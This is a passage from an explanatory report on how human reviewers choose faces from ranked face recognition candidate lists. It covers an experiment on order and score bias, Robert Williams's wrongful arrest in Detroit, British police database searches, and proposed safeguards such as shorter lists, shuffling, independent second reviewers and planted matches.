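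If the score caused the higher ratings, a police force could remove the effect by hiding scores, but that would do nothing if the order caused them.

The combined test is more informative about reviewers' choices. The same man had both first place and the highest score, which should have made reviewers more likely to choose him, but they showed no clear preference for him.

### How large a preference the result leaves possible

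With 110 choices, the 95% confidence interval for the top face's share runs from about 26% to 43%, which includes the 33% expected from an even split. At the upper end, people would choose the top face about one and a half times as often as each of the other two, which would matter a great deal in real searches. A test of this size had an 80% chance of detecting a preference only if the top face's true share were about 47% or more.

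The study is therefore good evidence against a very strong preference in this task but not against a moderate one. The same participants did show a strong bias in a second task, where the candidate with convictions for similar crimes received 51.2% of the choices.

The even split of choices is also hard to reconcile with the ratings. A rough calculation from the published averages and their spread suggests that if everyone had chosen the face they rated most similar, the face scored 98 would have received nearly half the choices. Participants may have rated a face higher because the software scored it as similar, then decided for themselves whether it showed the same man. Or the people whose ratings followed the scores may have mostly answered "none of them". Comparing each person's ratings with their choice could test the second explanation.

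The first explanation can't be a general rule, because software can affect judgments of identity too. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, found that labelling a pair of photographs "same person" made people more inclined to judge them a match. But that label gave people an answer, whereas someone who sees a score of 98 beside one face and 90 beside another still has to decide whether either is a match.

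The scores could also have made people more willing to choose somebody. All three scores were high on a scale of 0 to 100, and everyone saw them. If they made all three men look like plausible suspects, false alarms would increase while choices still split evenly among the men.

The study had no group that saw the same faces without scores, so it can't test whether the scores affected people's choices. Only 56.8% of participants chose someone in the criminal history task, which had no scores, but that task used a different probe and different candidates. In a pilot test, students had also found those candidates less like their probe. The difference in false alarms may therefore not be due to the scores.

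### One short list for each novice

Participants had no past searches from which to learn whether the software was reliable. One of the journal's peer reviewers objected that people who use these systems at work see many lists and probably develop a sense of when to rely on the software. That experience matters particularly for over-picking, because a reviewer who has found the match in first place hundreds of times has a reason to favour that place that the participants lacked. Experience could also teach a reviewer to distrust the top face, as it might in a passport office where almost every list contains only strangers. We can't tell from the novices' results which of these habits is more common.

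People comparing a probe with only three candidates also have little reason to stop early, but a reviewer with 50 or 200 may never look properly at the last ones. An order effect caused by fatigue or stopping too soon would therefore hardly appear in this experiment, even if it were strong in long lists.

No list contained a match, so the experiment could measure only how false alarms divided among three foils. It couldn't show whether a foil at the top draws people away from the right face further down, or whether favouring the top face would have helped when the software ranked the right face first.

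Stewart and Kukucka think their results underestimate the bias. They point out that the candidates did not look much like the probes, that real lists are longer, and that they kept inattentive participants in the analysis. They had planned to exclude anyone who misjudged more than one of six statements about the candidates, but only 21 of the 149 would have remained. Inattention probably weakened any effect of the scores. But the scores still affected the ratings, so inattention does not fully explain why choices were spread evenly across the candidates. Closer lookalikes might strengthen the bias, since people rely more on outside information when a decision is hard, but the experiment did not vary the difficulty of the decision.

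### No direct test with working reviewers

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested people who review ranked lists of faces at work while varying the true match's position in the list. It is therefore unknown whether they pick the first face too often.

The 2015 passport study had suitable participants and enough lists, but White and colleagues designed it to measure accuracy and did not analyse choices from their shuffled lists by rank or position. Other researchers cannot do that analysis from the published data, which give results for each participant and each applicant but not for each candidate on a list.

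If the original records include the face chosen on each list and its score, researchers could still use them to answer part of the question. They could measure how much more often officers chose high-ranked foils than low-ranked ones through resemblance alone, then subtract that from any preference for high-ranked foils in an unshuffled list. The positions of the chosen faces would also show whether officers favoured one part of the screen.

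Earlier work in Australia may have come closer. The University of Adelaide lists three conference papers that Heyer gave with colleagues in 2012 and 2013 on whether "decision aids" help people doing one-to-many searches with face recognition software. These aids might include scores or rankings, but the list gives only the papers' titles.

Individual cases cannot fill the gap, since they become known only after something has gone wrong, and reports of them seldom give the rank of the chosen face. One exception is the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Michigan, where Argueta and colleagues report that the examiner chose the candidate ranked ninth out of 243.

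## 2020 to 2026: candidate lists in police work, and proposals to show them differently

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches after a reviewer picked his photograph from a candidate list. In *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented him, describes this as the first publicly reported wrongful arrest caused by a false face recognition match. His lawsuit produced rare sworn testimony about the list, as well as testimony about how the police system displays its results.

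### How police systems present their lists

Michigan State Police ran the search for Detroit. The analyst, Jennifer Coulson, described the procedure in the ACLU's *Deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023). Two algorithms search the state's photographs, and each returns either 243 candidates or none. The system also queries the FBI, which returns either 50 candidates or none. The state's lists run from the highest match score to the lowest, with the score directly below each photograph. Coulson knew what the order meant, but said she did not look at the scores, although she could see them.

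Coulson usually compared only some of the 243 faces, about the first 25 with a clear probe and about the first 150 with a poorer one. The software's setting is therefore a poor guide to how many candidates a reviewer considers. She wrote up a comparison only if it produced a lead, so her reports leave out the candidates she rejected.

The FBI's candidate lists are shorter than those of New York's police. The FBI's lists had 2 to 50 candidates as of 2015, depending on what the user asked for, according to a description quoted in IT Law Wiki's *Next Generation Identification Interstate Photo System*. New York's police had a list of 200 or more in 2019, according to the affidavit published by the NACDL. In slides about its pilot system, the FBI (2014) promised police forces a ranked candidate list as an investigative lead. The system still returned a ranked list in February 2026, according to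 Biometric Update's *FBI leverages NGI biometric database, advanced forensics in high-profile abduction*.

British police search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. They run about 25,000 face searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software comes from Cognitec, which also supplied the Australian passport office. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test that the Home Office commissioned, describes the list length and minimum score as adjustable. The laboratory assumed lists of up to 200 candidates and noted that real ones may be somewhat shorter. It is unclear whether British operators see the scores or how they record a decision that nobody matches.

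### The list that led to Robert Williams

The probe came from a shop's security video. Michael King, a biometrics researcher hired by Williams's lawyers, examined it for *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (2023). The thief wore a baseball cap, shadows fell across his face, and King estimated that only 17 to 20 pixels separated his eyes. Software companies had told King that they could reliably process faces with 35 pixels between the eyes if other conditions were nearly ideal. Coulson herself rated the image as poor.

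The system searched about 49 million photographs and returned 486 candidates, 243 from an algorithm by Rank One and 243 from one by NEC. The FBI returned none. A photograph of Williams from an expired driving licence was ninth on the Rank One list. He was not on the NEC list. His newer licence photograph was in the database but appeared on neither list.

The missing photograph suggested that Williams was only a chance lookalike. His absence from the NEC list is weaker evidence of this, because that algorithm dated from about 2011 and King doubts that it could handle such a poor image. Coulson knew that Williams was missing from the NEC list but did not act on it. No protocol required her to check his other photographs.

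Her comparison form listed 13 features. The cap, facial hair or camera angle fully or partly hid eight of them, which left the eyes, nose, mouth, cheeks and facial hair. She judged these consistent with Williams and sent the result to a senior colleague, who approved it four minutes later. The colleague saw the probe and Williams's photograph, but not the candidate lists or the notes on the 13 features.

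Detroit police then put Williams in a photo line-up. The security contractor who picked him had not seen the theft and knew the thief only from the same video. Michigan State Police had warned in bold capitals on their report that the result was a lead and not grounds for arrest. Detroit police nevertheless wrote in a report that face recognition "came back with a hit", according to PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws*. Police held Williams for thirty hours, and prosecutors later dropped the charges.

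Coulson passed over eight faces ranked above Williams, which shows only that reviewers do not always take the top face. The order may still have influenced her. A reviewer who works down the list and stops at the first convincing lookalike could easily stop at the ninth face. Coulson said she would typically have continued, but she could not remember whether she did in this case or how many faces she compared. Ninth place is within the top 4% of the list, but the software also puts the closest lookalikes there, so resemblance could explain her choice just as well.

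Williams's case also became public because the choice was wrong and police acted on it. Such cases cannot be used to estimate how often reviewers choose the first face, or how often that choice is right. Even the type of error is uncertain, because the thief's photograph may not have been on any of the lists.

In *Big Brother Can't Watch What He Can't See* (2026), the solicitor Iain Gould describes a more recent British case, in which his client Alvi Choudhury was mistakenly arrested after Thames Valley Police searched the Police National Database for a man wanted for burglary. The length of the candidate list and Choudhury's place on it do not appear to be public, so the case adds little about rank.

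### Eight proposals and where they come from

Researchers and practitioners have suggested several ways to reduce such errors. Most of the ideas come from work on fingerprints or eyewitnesses, and few have been tested directly on face recognition candidate lists.

| Proposal | Origin | Test on face lists |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter lists | Face searches | Yes, in 2018 |
| Shuffled order and hidden scores | Fingerprints | Random scores on three faces, with no comparison group without scores |
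| An answer recorded before the score appears | Other forensic comparisons | None known |
| One candidate at a time | Eyewitness line-ups | Part of the 2018 passport test, but not compared with a normal display |
| A warning that the person may be absent | Eyewitness line-ups | No known comparison with and without the warning |
| Known-innocent faces added to the list | Eyewitness line-ups | None known |
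| A second reviewer who does not know the first answer | Other forensic comparisons | None known with working reviewers |
| Known matches planted in daily work | Passport study of 2015; a similar method with fingerprints in 2011 | None known |

### Shorter lists and score cut-offs

Shorter lists have the best direct support, since reviewers were less accurate with 100 candidates in the 2018 experiments. The main objection is that a poor probe can push the true match far down the list. Coulson therefore read further when the probe was poor. But a poor probe also makes faces harder to judge, so she reviewed the most candidates when she was most likely to make a mistake. Williams would have been left off a list limited to eight candidates, but not one limited to ten.

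In a 2023 talk, *Face Quality As a Gate for Launching Forensic Searches*, King argued for stopping some searches through stronger safeguards on the images police may search with when they investigate minor crimes. Requiring a minimum image quality would have prevented the search that led police to Williams. It would also prevent some searches that could find the right person, so it makes more sense for a shoplifting case than for a murder.

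The National Physical Laboratory tested a minimum score on the British software, using photographs of 401 volunteers and a gallery of about 180,000 images. With the minimum set at 0.9, none of the 3,914 searches for people who weren't in the gallery returned any candidates. But the software returned the true match in only 91.9% of searches for people who were in the gallery, compared with almost 100% with no minimum.

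The absence of errors in 3,914 searches may not carry over to the full database, which is about 100 times as large. If the searches count as independent, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.08%. If that rate grew in proportion to database size, up to 8% of searches for people not in the national database could return a stranger. The uncertainty is larger than these figures indicate, because the searches involved only 401 people.

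Police appear to use a lower cut-off than 0.9, since the Home Office reports that the software finds more than 99% of matches at the operational setting. The laboratory found that, at 0.8, searches for people who were not in the database returned a stranger for 9.9% of Black women's photographs, 0.4% of Black men's and 0.04% of white people's. A stricter cut-off would remove most of these strangers, but it would also remove more true matches for some groups than for others. At 0.9, the software returned 98% of the matches for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people.

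The police briefly tried a stricter setting on the national database. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* quotes documents in which forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". According to the same documents, the change significantly reduced the effect of bias. The complaint is plausible, but it does not by itself show how many useful leads the forces lost, because they would also have seen fewer results if the setting had removed only people other than the person they were looking for.

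### Shuffling the list and hiding the scores

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* notes that some fingerprint examiners want the software to hide the scores and shuffle the candidates, and it argues for similar safeguards with faces. Reviewers could then no longer favour a face because the software gave it a high score or rank. The evidence for this benefit is mixed. In the paper's experiment, people rated the first, top-scored face as more similar to the probe but did not choose it more often.

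The drawback is easier to estimate. In the British test, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 match-present searches. It ranked the right person second in two of the other three, and could not process the photograph in the last. In searches like these, a reviewer can use the order to predict almost exactly where the match will be if it is on the list.

Shuffling a long list discards the software's ranking, so a reviewer who stops early is more likely to miss the match. If the probe is good and the match is on the list, a reviewer who looks at the first 25 of 243 ranked faces will nearly always see it. After shuffling, the same reviewer would see it only about 10% of the time. Looking at 150 faces would raise this to 62%. Shuffling therefore makes sense only for a list short enough to read in full. An agency could keep the software's ten best candidates and shuffle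 those.

Shuffling even a short list removes information that would help the reviewer choose between two equally convincing faces. If the right person is definitely on the list, the face ranked first is a far better choice than the one ranked fifth, but a reviewer who sees the list shuffled has to guess between them. In a real search, however, the person may not be on the list, and rank does not help the reviewer judge whether they are, because some face always comes first.

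The score does help. Suppose that half of all searches are match-present and that the scores behave as they did in the British test. The top candidate would score below 0.9 in about 8% of match-present searches and in practically all match-absent ones. The chance that a list with a low top score contains the match is then

0.081 ÷ (0.081 + 1) ≈ 7.5%

A reviewer who saw that score would have good reason to answer "none". Hiding it would remove a strong safeguard against false alarms.

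These figures depend on good photographs. The volunteers' images had about 200 pixels between the eyes, roughly ten times as many as the image of the thief in Detroit. King explains that as resolution falls, true matches get lower scores and become harder to separate from strangers. The order and scores therefore contain less information when the probe is poor, so shuffling does the least harm in those cases.

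### Recording an answer before the score appears

A reviewer could also judge a short, shuffled list without scores, record an answer, then see the ranks and scores and decide whether to change the answer. The reviewer would form an independent opinion and still benefit from the software. The list has to be shuffled at first because a ranked list would show which candidate scored highest, even with the scores hidden.

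Comparing the two recorded answers would also show how often the software changes people's minds. On lists where the correct answer is known, an agency could see whether those changes corrected errors or introduced them. This matters because the software's output can sway people, as the "same person" labels did in the 2020 experiment.

The extra step takes time, and busy reviewers might enter a careless first answer because they know they can revise it. Others might defend their first choice even when a low score should make them doubt it. Nobody appears to have measured either effect with face recognition candidate lists.

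### Three ideas from eyewitness line-ups

Some police forces show witnesses line-up photographs one at a time, so that witnesses compare each face with their memory instead of picking the best of the group. Reviewers of a candidate list can make a similar mistake, because one face is always the closest even if all of them are wrong. The students in the 2018 passport test first judged the candidates one at a time and did fairly well, but other features of the test could explain their scores.

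Coulson testified that she already compared candidates one by one. That did not prevent the error, but she worked in rank order and could see the scores. Viewing faces separately probably works better when the order is random and the reviewer must look at every face before choosing.

Police also often tell witnesses that the culprit may not be in the line-up. A similar warning to reviewers would be easy to add but may have little effect. Participants in the 1999 study knew that half the arrays lacked the target and still often chose a stranger. A warning could also make people more cautious overall, which would reduce hits along with false alarms. Reviewers would learn more from a message about the specific search, such as "the top score is lower than for most true matches".

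The third idea is to add faces of people who could not have committed the crime. A good line-up has one suspect among people known to be innocent, so a witness who picks anyone else is known to be wrong. On a candidate list, every face belongs to a potential suspect, so a wrong choice can't be detected this way.

An agency could replace the four lowest-ranked faces on a list of eight with four people known to be innocent who look just as much like the probe. If reviewers made false alarms on 53% of match-absent lists, the estimated rate for facial reviewers in the 2015 test, about half of those errors would fall on the added faces, and the agency would recognize them immediately. Wrong selections that could start an investigation would fall to about 27% of match-absent lists. The agency would lose any true match ranked fifth to eighth, but such matches should be rare with good photographs.

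Suitable faces are hard to find because the added people must look as much like the probe as the software's own candidates do. Michigan's candidates came from 49 million photographs, and a small set of known-innocent people would rarely contain such close lookalikes. If the added faces were less similar, reviewers would pick them less often and the method would catch fewer errors. People might also object to their photographs being used this way.

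### A second reviewer and planted matches

Michigan already had a second check, but Coulson's colleague knew whom Coulson had chosen and saw no other candidates, so the colleague could only agree or disagree. An independent second reviewer would get the whole list in a new order, without knowing the first reviewer's choice. Police would pursue a candidate only if both reviewers chose the same one.

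At the rates estimated from the 2015 passport test, two facial reviewers working independently would both choose somebody on about 28% of match-absent lists (0.53 × 0.53). If every foil were equally likely to be chosen, they would agree on the same one on only 3.5% of lists. But both would often choose the closest lookalike, so they should agree on a stranger on between 3.5% and 28% of lists. Both would find the true match on about 24% of match-present lists, half as many as one reviewer would find alone. Agencies could recover some of the lost matches by sending disagreements to a specialist examiner.

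A second reviewer who doesn't know the first reviewer's answer may still make the same mistake after reading the case file. The 2025 bias study cites an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. The study's own participants most often chose the candidate with convictions for similar crimes.

None of these changes would measure how many errors an agency's reviewers still make. White and colleagues therefore proposed planting known matches among the lists that officers check every day. The 2011 fingerprint study showed that professionals can receive test lists through their usual software without noticing. If one of the 60 lists an officer checks each day contained a planted match, the agency could measure that officer's hit rate to within about seven percentage points in a year of about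 220 working days. An office with 24 reviewers could measure its overall hit rate just as precisely in about two weeks.

Planted matches would also make matches less rare, which might help officers notice them. The office would have to intercept these tests before anyone acted on them. It could estimate false alarms without planted lists, because nearly every honest applicant whom reviewers flag and examiners later clear is a false alarm.

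Police would need security-camera images of people whose identity they know for certain and who they are sure are in the database. Solved cases are a biased source, because a face search may have helped to solve them. The British test by the National Physical Laboratory is a better source, because all 7,427 of its searches have known answers. The evaluation left out operators' decisions, but police could give a sample of its candidate lists to the people who review such lists at work.

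### What the rules say about the list

Published rules mostly cover who must check a result and what police may do with it. According to the Home Office, when a force searches the British national database, a trained user and an investigating officer must look at any potential match, and the force must seek other evidence. The National Physical Laboratory says the number of candidates depends on the case. Investigators can therefore ask for a longer list in a difficult search, but there is no common standard for when the extra candidates are worth the risk.

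Police can also ask the Home Office to search passport and immigration photographs. The Home Office's *Handling facial image search requests from law enforcement organisations*, updated in April 2026, requires at least two members of staff to confirm a match. If they find no match, they must report "no match found", which, according to the guidance, does not mean the person is absent from the database. The published version, which leaves out some restricted passages, does not set a list length or require the second person to work without knowing the first person's answer.

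The same guidance tells staff to consider any other police information that would help them decide. Some of it may be useful, such as the person's age or a visible scar, but a suspect's criminal record would be more likely to bias staff. Police could also count evidence twice if staff confirm a match partly because the candidate lives near the crime scene, and detectives then treat the address as independent support for the match.

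In the United States, the Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Facial Recognition FRS Privacy Policy* is typical in treating a result only as an investigative lead. Detroit went further when it settled with Williams in June 2024. According to the ACLU, its police must have independent and reliable evidence before they arrest someone identified by face recognition, and the city must audit the cases since 2017 in which they used the technology to obtain a warrant. Police also may not make arrests based on photo line-ups generated from a face search, Gander Newsroom reports. The line-up rule addresses a weakness in the case against Williams, because a witness may pick the software's candidate simply for looking like the culprit.

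The settlement's disclosure rule comes closest to regulating the list. Examiners must tell detectives, courts and lawyers critical facts about a search, including what makes it less reliable, according to the ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*. In a case like Williams's, those facts could include his ninth place on the list, the poor probe image and the absence of his newer photograph. They would have given a detective specific reasons to doubt the match, which the general warning on the Michigan report did not.

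The British government consulted until 12 February 2026 on a new legal framework for police use of face recognition, according to techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework*. The Home Office has also bought a new algorithm for the national database and planned to begin operational tests in early 2026. It says police can use the new software at settings where accuracy does not differ significantly between demographic groups. The new algorithm will give forces a reason to revisit the length of their candidate lists and the minimum score, since a minimum score chosen for one algorithm does not carry over to another.
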